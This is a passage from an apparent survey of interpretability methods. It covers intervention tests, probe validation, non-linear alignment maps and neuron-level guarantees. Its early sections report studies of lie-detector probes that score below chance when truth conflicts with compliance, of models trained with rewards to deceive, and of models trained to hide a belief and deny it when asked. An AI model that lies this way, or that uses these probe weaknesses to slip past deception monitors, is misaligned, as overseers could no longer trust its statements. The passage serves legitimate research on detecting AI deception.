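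von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play. Models answered factual questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the probes distinguished the true answers from the characters' false ones. But each false answer followed a prompt describing a character and each true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the same character prompt.

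They also built three sets of conflict inputs. In the first, a scoring rule and worked examples rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the model played a character who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the right answer broke a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and a wrong answer followed it.

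The table shows AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
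| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance when truth conflicted with compliance. The eighth scored well there only because it ranked answers backwards in other tests. von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on prompts that told the model to answer wrongly, so its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training included no role-play of this kind.

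Passing all three conflict tests doesn't rule out other proxies. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. It must have been tracking something nobody had yet identified.

A truth probe can also track the model's answer rather than the truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers in a conversation and then left it unchanged. As the conversation went on, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept.

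### Intervening on truth and deception

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated truth from the coming answer with a simple game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the truth and the answer that the game prescribes are identical, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials they are opposites, which means that

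AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

In versions of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC for truth on rival trials was 0.006 at the last layer. The same activations still contained the truth, because a second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 on them. The first probe had tracked something much closer to the prescribed answer. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000.

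Jayabahu also steered the models. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction from the better truth probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu then steered a version that had only been instructed to deceive, and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. At layer 32, steering with the better truth probe moved this rate between 37% and 52%, while steering with the probe trained on allies moved it between 16% and 93%. This is roughly what we would expect if the first direction were an unused detector and the second an answer unit. But the steering pushed every trial the same way, so it may simply have favoured one answer.

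Patching along each direction on conflict pairs would be a sharper test. Suppose an ally asks in the base and the bit is 0, while a rival asks in the source and the bit is 1. Copying the truth should change the model's answer from 0 to 1, while copying the prescribed answer should leave it at 0. If the source's bit is 0, the predictions reverse.

Ablation has given similarly incomplete evidence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false. They split a truth probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and removed groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed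 1%. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe features and 1.0% for random ones, so the advantage of the shared features was much smaller.

In one test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy did not improve. Tiwari and colleagues explain this as the loss of a truth signal that favours "True". But removing features that merely promote the word "True" would have the same effect. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish the two explanations, because the answer "True" would then mean the statement is false.

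*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered an AI agent towards honesty when a detector predicted deception, before the agent had decided how to act. The share of honest outcomes started at 50% and peaked at a steering strength of 2.0. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid outcomes, so a fall in dishonesty can just mean that the agent has stopped working properly. The paper bases its labels on what the agent did and does not claim to have detected an intent to deceive.

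### Why real examples of deception are scarce

Better tests need examples that everyone can agree are deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why these are hard to find. Strategic deception matters most for safety. It means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to react to the name. A model asked to play a liar may be following instructions in a fiction that everyone understands. And a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

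Testing behaviour in other situations should help distinguish a strategy from a reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet but only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. They recommend similar experiments on models, changing what a model has been led to believe and checking whether its behaviour adapts.

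Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief. One version believed its user was female. It used feminine word forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. It stated the belief in its written reasoning in both cases, which makes this a far clearer lie than most.

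Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. For the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also corrected an error in the published code for an earlier deception probe. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate, down from at least 96%.

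Cooney and colleagues point out that this approach is partly circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set can only include lies that some existing method can detect. It may therefore leave out the lies that matter most.

### When the concept and proxy never separate

Suppose that every available picture shows either both a dog and grass or neither. Then d = g in every picture, and any activation that depends on one depends on the other in the same way. Two cells of the crossed design are empty, and there are no conflict pairs. We can still use ablation and the no-change pairs, but in both tests the table gives the same predictions for a used detector and a proxy detector.

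Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that even a couple of exceptions to the correlation are enough to separate them in theory. Researchers can often create these exceptions, because a network will process any picture of the right size. They can draw a dog on sand even if nobody has photographed one. The result then depends on how the network handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

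A detector is harder to tell from a proxy when the same people write all the labels for a truth probe, because the labels don't distinguish what is true from what those people believe. Separating the two requires a case in which someone knows that the labellers are wrong. Marks and colleagues cite a related concern about models trained on human feedback, since good behaviour and behaviour that wins approval may predict the training reward equally well.

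Tracing the component's inputs can provide indirect evidence. A neuron that draws on fur and snout detectors is more likely to detect dogs than one that draws on green-texture detectors. But the labels of those detectors need testing too. If no evidence distinguishes the two properties, the claim still has to cover both.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers face a related problem in deciding what a signal represents. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres in a frog's eye respond best to small, dark, moving objects. In a pond these are often flies, which the frog eats, but frogs also snap at small pellets that move past them. It is therefore unclear whether the fibres detect flies or small, dark, moving objects in general.

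Experiments show that the frog's cells respond to moving pellets but not to motionless flies, so they track small dark moving things. But no experiment of this kind shows whether responding to a pellet is a mistake. If a signal represents whatever causes it, the frog's signal means "fly or pellet" and is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds to both dogs and empty lawns could be a flawless detector of "dog or grass".

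One answer is to look at the cells' function. They evolved because they helped frogs catch food, so they fail at that function when they respond to a pellet. Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things nearly always coincided in the frogs' past, natural selection favoured responding to one as much as the other. Training a network on male professors and female nurses likewise rewarded attention to gender as much as attention to profession. With a network, however, we can also consider what its designers intended. Marks and colleagues do this when they argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the labels.

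Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the rest of the animal uses the signal. Snapping benefits the frog only if the object is food, so the signal means food and is wrong when the pellet triggers it. For a dog neuron, one would ask what has to be true for the network's answer to serve its purpose. Karen Neander objected that this makes the frog's cells represent something they cannot detect, and that scientists need the content "small, dark and moving" to explain how the frog's vision works.

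Fodor's own answer is that errors depend on correct cases, but correct cases don't depend on errors. Someone may mistake a horse for a cow on a dark night. That wouldn't happen if cows didn't normally make people think of cows, but cows would still make people think of cows if nobody ever mistook a horse for one. Similarly, the dog neuron's response to grass is an error if it depends on the response to dogs and not the other way round. Researchers could test this by retraining the network to lose one response and checking whether the other survives, though the result would apply to the retrained network, which may differ from the original. For the frog, this approach seems to support "small dark moving thing", because flies excite the cells only by looking like one.

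The answer affects how one scores a truth probe. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, and the probe doesn't flag the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a missed lie, because they define lying relative to what the model believes as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false when making it. By this definition, the probe was right not to flag the statement if the role-play changed what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues justify their definition by the probe's purpose, since users see the same false statement whatever the model's reason for making it.

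## Why guarantees weaken as components grow

A neuron's activation is a single number, so it can carry only limited information at a time. Many concepts don't fit in one neuron, so researchers often test attention heads, whole layers or larger modules instead. Larger components pass intervention tests more easily, so a pass is weaker evidence that the component computes the intended concept. This has several separate causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

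### Patching a whole layer

In GPT-2 small, a patch can replace anything from one number to many thousands.

| What the patch replaces | Numbers replaced |
|---|---|
| One MLP neuron at one token | 1 |
| One attention head at one token | 64 |
| The residual stream at one token | 768 |
| One layer's MLP neurons at one token | 3,072 |
| The residual stream at every token of a 15-token sentence | 11,520 |

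Any of these numbers can encode information besides the concept. The general-purpose part in the last section passed the conflict-pair test because the information about the dog moved, but everything else moved with it.

Once the patch covers a whole layer, the test can lose its content altogether. Let H(x) be the residual stream after some layer, at every token of the input x, and let F be the computation of all later layers. Those layers draw on nothing but the stream, so the network's output on x is F(H(x)). Patching the entire stream from a source s into a base b gives

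F(H(s)) = the output on s

The patched run reproduces the source's output exactly, whatever the layer computes, even in an untrained network. Suppose someone claims that a layer detects dogs and checks whether the answer becomes "dog" when the source shows a dog. Every layer will pass this test on inputs that the network answers correctly. Replacing the entire output of a multi-layer module has the same effect, because its results go through the same stream.

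Patching a single token can come close to this. After the final layer, a language model computes its next word from the last token's stream alone, so patching that stream also reproduces the source's answer. This probably explains why swapping the whole activation transferred the answer letter every time in at least one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

The test is informative only for pairs where the hypothesis predicts an answer different from the source's. In the earlier addition network, the hypothesis about x + y predicted 14 when the source's answer was 15, so patching the whole layer would have failed the test.

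### Too many combinations to test

If a component might respond to k yes-or-no properties of the input, those properties can combine in 2^k ways. Ten properties give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give 1,048,576. Each patch uses a base input and a source input, so even ten properties give 1,024 × 1,024 pairs, or over a million.

A researcher can find a failure without testing every combination of property values. Suppose the component fails only when m particular properties take particular values, and the researcher sets each property to one of two values at random with equal odds. The failure then appears in one test out of 2^m on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the researcher needs 11 tests if m is 2, 95 if m is 5, about 3,070 if m is 10 and 3.1 million if m is 20. The number of tests needed therefore depends on how many properties interact to cause the failure, which nobody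 knows in advance for a large component.

Even a single neuron computes its activation from the whole residual stream, so properties other than the intended concept can affect it. But a claim about one activation is narrow, and a researcher can often guess which few properties might matter. Researchers can't narrow down the candidates this way for a whole layer.

### A map for every algorithm

A larger component also offers more ways to read a concept out of it, and a search through enough of them will find one that works. Distributed alignment search (DAS) limits the search to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the search can use any reversible map.

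They proved that for any network and any algorithm for its task, some map makes every swap between real inputs give the predicted answer. The proof needs five assumptions:

- one can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activation;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons and layers, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place;
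- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable, with some reservations. They show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third may fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, though in practice such models seem able to produce every word.

A simplified construction shows that swaps can succeed even if the network never computes the concept. Suppose the map turns each activation into a pair (z, r), where z is the concept's value and r is a label unique to the input, which is possible because no two inputs share an activation. Replacing the z of an empty street picture with the z of a dog picture gives the pair ("dog", label of that street). No natural input has this pair, so whoever builds the map can assign it to any unused activation from which the network answers "dog". Doing this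 for every pair of inputs makes every swap succeed. The network doesn't have to compute z, because the map can compute it from the identity of the input. Such a map is a large lookup table, and the patched activations it creates are off-distribution.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next was a rotation, and the most flexible was a small reversible neural network. On the equality task from earlier sections, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the layers before it, which seems to be evidence about where the network computes the equalities. With the flexible map, scores were close to perfect in every layer. The flexible map also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on an untrained network.

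They then studied how language models supply the right name in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. The algorithm under test stores whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, then outputs the other name. The flexible map gave an IIA of 100% in untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which could not do the task at all. The two smallest models still could not do the task after training, but the map also aligned the algorithm with them, less accurately than before training.

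In practice, flexible maps can make many algorithms appear to fit a network, but not all of them. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first input and does everything else in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small, since the layers did seem to hold the first input.

These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations assume that networks store concepts as directions or flat subspaces, so they will miss any concept stored in another way. But every algorithm passes the test if they allow every map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose which maps to allow between these extremes.

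### Limiting the map

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the start. This suggests that the rotation's score reflected something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The rotation's score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

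Another option is to penalize a map for its complexity. One version scores a map by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the number needed to correct its mistakes. A single direction that makes a few errors could then score better than a lookup table of a million pairs that makes none. But the result depends on how one chooses to describe the maps. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never resolved it.

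The most practical response is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. The flexible maps did well on new sentences, but their IIA was low when those sentences used names absent from training, as it would be for a lookup table with no entries for those names. Passing such a check still isn't conclusive, as the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small showed.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) relied on checks of this kind when they extended DAS to Alpaca, an older language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to answer yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. Suppose the base asks about $1.00 with bounds of $2.00 and $8.00, and the source asks about $9.00 with bounds of $1.00 and $5.00. The right answer to both is no. But if a subspace stores whether the price is above the lower bound, patching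 it from the source into the base should change the answer to yes, because the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound.

| What the subspace supposedly stores | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | 60% |
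| The two bounds as a unit | 72% | 60% |

The first two hypotheses clearly did better. Their scores are the best across layers, positions and three runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The search also had a lot of freedom, since its rotation matrix had 4,096 by 4,096 entries (16.8 million) and each comparison took up 5% to 10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

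The evidence that the subspaces were meaningful came from testing them in new settings. A rotation learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% with those bounds and 95% with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. For the hypothesis with both comparisons, the score was 83% both when irrelevant text came before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

Wu and colleagues ran the same search on an untrained network of the same design. Some subspaces scored 69%, about as high as the two weaker hypotheses in Alpaca, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The search also found a subspace that made the network favour the words "dog" and "give". These scores all fell to 0% on the checks with new settings and on a second untrained network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the structure had arisen by chance, and added that this might be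 more likely in very large models.

### Many explanations for one network

Even without a flexible map, a network can satisfy several incompatible explanations at once. For example, "exactly one of a and b" can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". These formulas use different intermediate steps, so one would expect an intervention test to show which one a network uses.

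Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute this function, known as XOR. The network was small enough for them to examine every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as sets of logic gates, an average of about 536 each. The researchers also searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two candidate formulas. They found 159 different matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula.

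Larger networks had far more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Méloux and colleagues counted only the smaller circuits, so the true numbers are higher.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very few chances to fail. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A richer task therefore narrows the choice, but may not narrow it to one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

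Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is less reassuring for monitoring, because the labels "dog" and "grass" are useful only to the extent that they predict different things about new pictures.

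### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

Explanations of large models rarely get a perfect score, and a middling score is hard to interpret. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which inputs an explanation covers. It keeps the inputs that the model answers correctly and swaps the component's activation between every pair, in both directions. Two inputs count as connected if both swaps give the answer the explanation predicts. The method then looks for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. A classifier then learns to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

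Their first test used GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute

y = (p and q) or r

with p, q and r each true half the time. DAS found a subspace in a middle layer that seemed to hold y, with an IIA of 78%. The bucket showed that the explanation worked mainly when "p and q" was false, in which case y is the same as r. The subspace was probably tracking only r. One can check that this fits the score. If r is true in the source, the predicted and actual answers are both "true". If r is false, the prediction depends on the source's value of "p and q" and the actual answer depends on the base's, and these agree in (¼)² + (¾)² = 62.5% of pairs. The expected score is then

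½ × 100% + ½ × 62.5% ≈ 81%

which is close to 78%.

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "p and q" and recovered the whole formula. They conclude that the model doesn't use an equivalent formula, "(p or r) and (q or r)". Searching for "p or r" and "q or r" would make that conclusion safer, because Méloux and colleagues often found two formulas in the same network.

A test on Gemma-2-2B used lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last, but failed for the six in between. A classifier that used only this rule selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, but the first has the advantage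 that its range can be stated in a sentence.

A high score inside a bucket can be weak evidence, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace for the language of a city had an overall IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But two English-speaking cities form a no-change pair, so a patch that did nothing would also pass. The same is true of GPT-2 inputs where "p and q" is true, because y is then always true. The Gemma position results are better evidence, because a swap between the first statement and the last should change the answer.

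### Building up from small parts

If a large component is too hard to test as a unit, one can test its parts and combine the results. Suppose ten parts produce an answer together, and the answer is right whenever all ten work. Each part passes 299 tests without a failure, which, by the earlier formula, supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. It gives

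failure rate of the whole ≤ 10 × 1% = 10%

chance that at least one of the ten limits is wrong ≤ 10 × 5% = 50%

So we can be only 50% confident that the whole fails less than 10% of the time. The rule applies whether or not the failures are independent.

Raising the confidence back to 95% requires 99.5% confidence in each part, and therefore

n = log(0.005)/log(0.99) ≈ 528

tests per part without a failure, instead of 299. The failure rate of the whole would still be only below 10%. Bringing that down to 1% means showing that each part fails less than 0.1% of the time, which takes 5,296 tests per part.

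Testing the whole component directly would take far less work, since 299 passes would establish the 1% limit. Testing small parts separately is worthwhile when each has so few possible inputs that a researcher can try them all. For example, a tree of 19 parts could combine 20 yes-or-no properties, with each part turning two values into one. Each part has four possible inputs, so 76 tests cover every input to every part. Covering every input to the whole tree would take 1,048,576 tests.

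This reasoning fails if the inputs change. A part that fails only on photographs taken at night will look reliable if 1% of the test pictures show night scenes, but it will fail half the time on a security camera that records day and night equally. The inputs can also change inside the network, because altering an early part changes what later parts receive.

It also fails if the parts interact in ways the account leaves out. Suppose a network answers "dog" when the outputs of two parts add up to more than 1, and for some picture they should add up to 1.5. If either output is 0.3 too low, the sum is 1.2 and the answer is still right. If both are 0.3 too low, the sum is 0.9 and the answer is wrong, even though each part passed when tested while the other was accurate. Something similar may have happened in the transformer that checked brackets, where two explanations together recovered less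 of the performance than either did alone.

### Proofs from mechanisms

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Consider a network that outputs which of two four-digit numbers is larger. Running all 100 million pairs would show whether it is always right, but exhaustive testing would be infeasible for longer inputs. Suppose we know that four parts of the network each compare one pair of digits and a fifth combines their results. Checking each digit part takes 100 cases. Each of these parts can output "less", "equal" or "greater", so the fifth has 3⁴ = 81 cases. If all 481 checks succeed, the network must be right on all 100 million pairs.

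Components that the explanation leaves out still affect the output, so a proof has to bound their effect, and the guarantee weakens as their number grows. Suppose the known mechanism gives the right answer a lead of at least 3 over the wrong one, and each remaining component can reduce this lead by at most 0.2. With 14 such components, the worst case is a loss of 2.8, and the proof succeeds. With 100, the worst case is a loss of 20, and it fails. If the 100 effects were random, they would mostly cancel and typically add up to about 2, but the proof has to allow for the worst case until someone explains those components too.

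A proof also needs an exact definition of the concept. Arithmetic defines "larger" exactly, but no one has a formula for whether a picture contains a dog, so a proof about dogs would have to treat some set of labels as correct, including its mistakes.

Combining checks on parts requires that the explanation match the network at each step, which Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, express in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Let τ translate the network's activations into the values in the explanation, let c be one step of the explanation, and let π(c) be the parts of the network that carry it out. The requirement is

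c(τ(a)) = τ(π(c)(a))

for every activation a. For the digit parts, reading two digits from the activations and comparing them must give the same result as letting the network compare them and reading its verdict. If the equation holds for each step, it holds for any chain of them. Ordinary causal abstraction asks for less, namely that interventions on the explanation and on the network lead to matching outputs.

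Lorenz and Tull believe the stricter form is new for causal models, and they leave open how often real cases satisfy it. Satisfying it wouldn't make an explanation unique. When Méloux and colleagues imposed a condition of the same form on every logic gate, the average circuit still had over 500 interpretations.

### How small a part can be

Single neurons would be the easiest parts to test if each had one job. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most researchers had for years been largely wrong in thinking that neurons mix unrelated concepts too thoroughly to have one job each. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

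Cammarata warns against relying on these percentages, because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as the neuron growing to cover neighbouring concepts. In an intervention test, a label such as "Titanic" therefore holds only above some level of activation, and that level has to be part of the claim.

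In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that adds only one concept may still respond to several topics. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer John. An automatic description based on the neuron's activations didn't mention "John". Testing this neuron by editing inputs would make it look like a mixture of two topics, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

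They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This is consistent with the earlier finding that swapping one neuron of GPT-2 XL never had the predicted effect. Researchers can now label a single neuron more confidently, but a claim about how the model uses neurons will often have to cover a group of them.

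Single neurons have had moderate success as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to flag harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested sparsity by zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some had several.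 Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the test compared passages that activated a neuron with random text, which rarely contains concepts similar to the labelled one, so a label could score well even if it named a proxy.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

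A guarantee built up from single neurons weakens as the number of neurons grows. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. If each of the 320 has a failure rate below 1%, the union bound only puts the layer's failure rate below 320%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that the layer fails less than 10% of the time would require each neuron to pass about 28,000 tests without failing, for a total of about 9 million tests across the layer.
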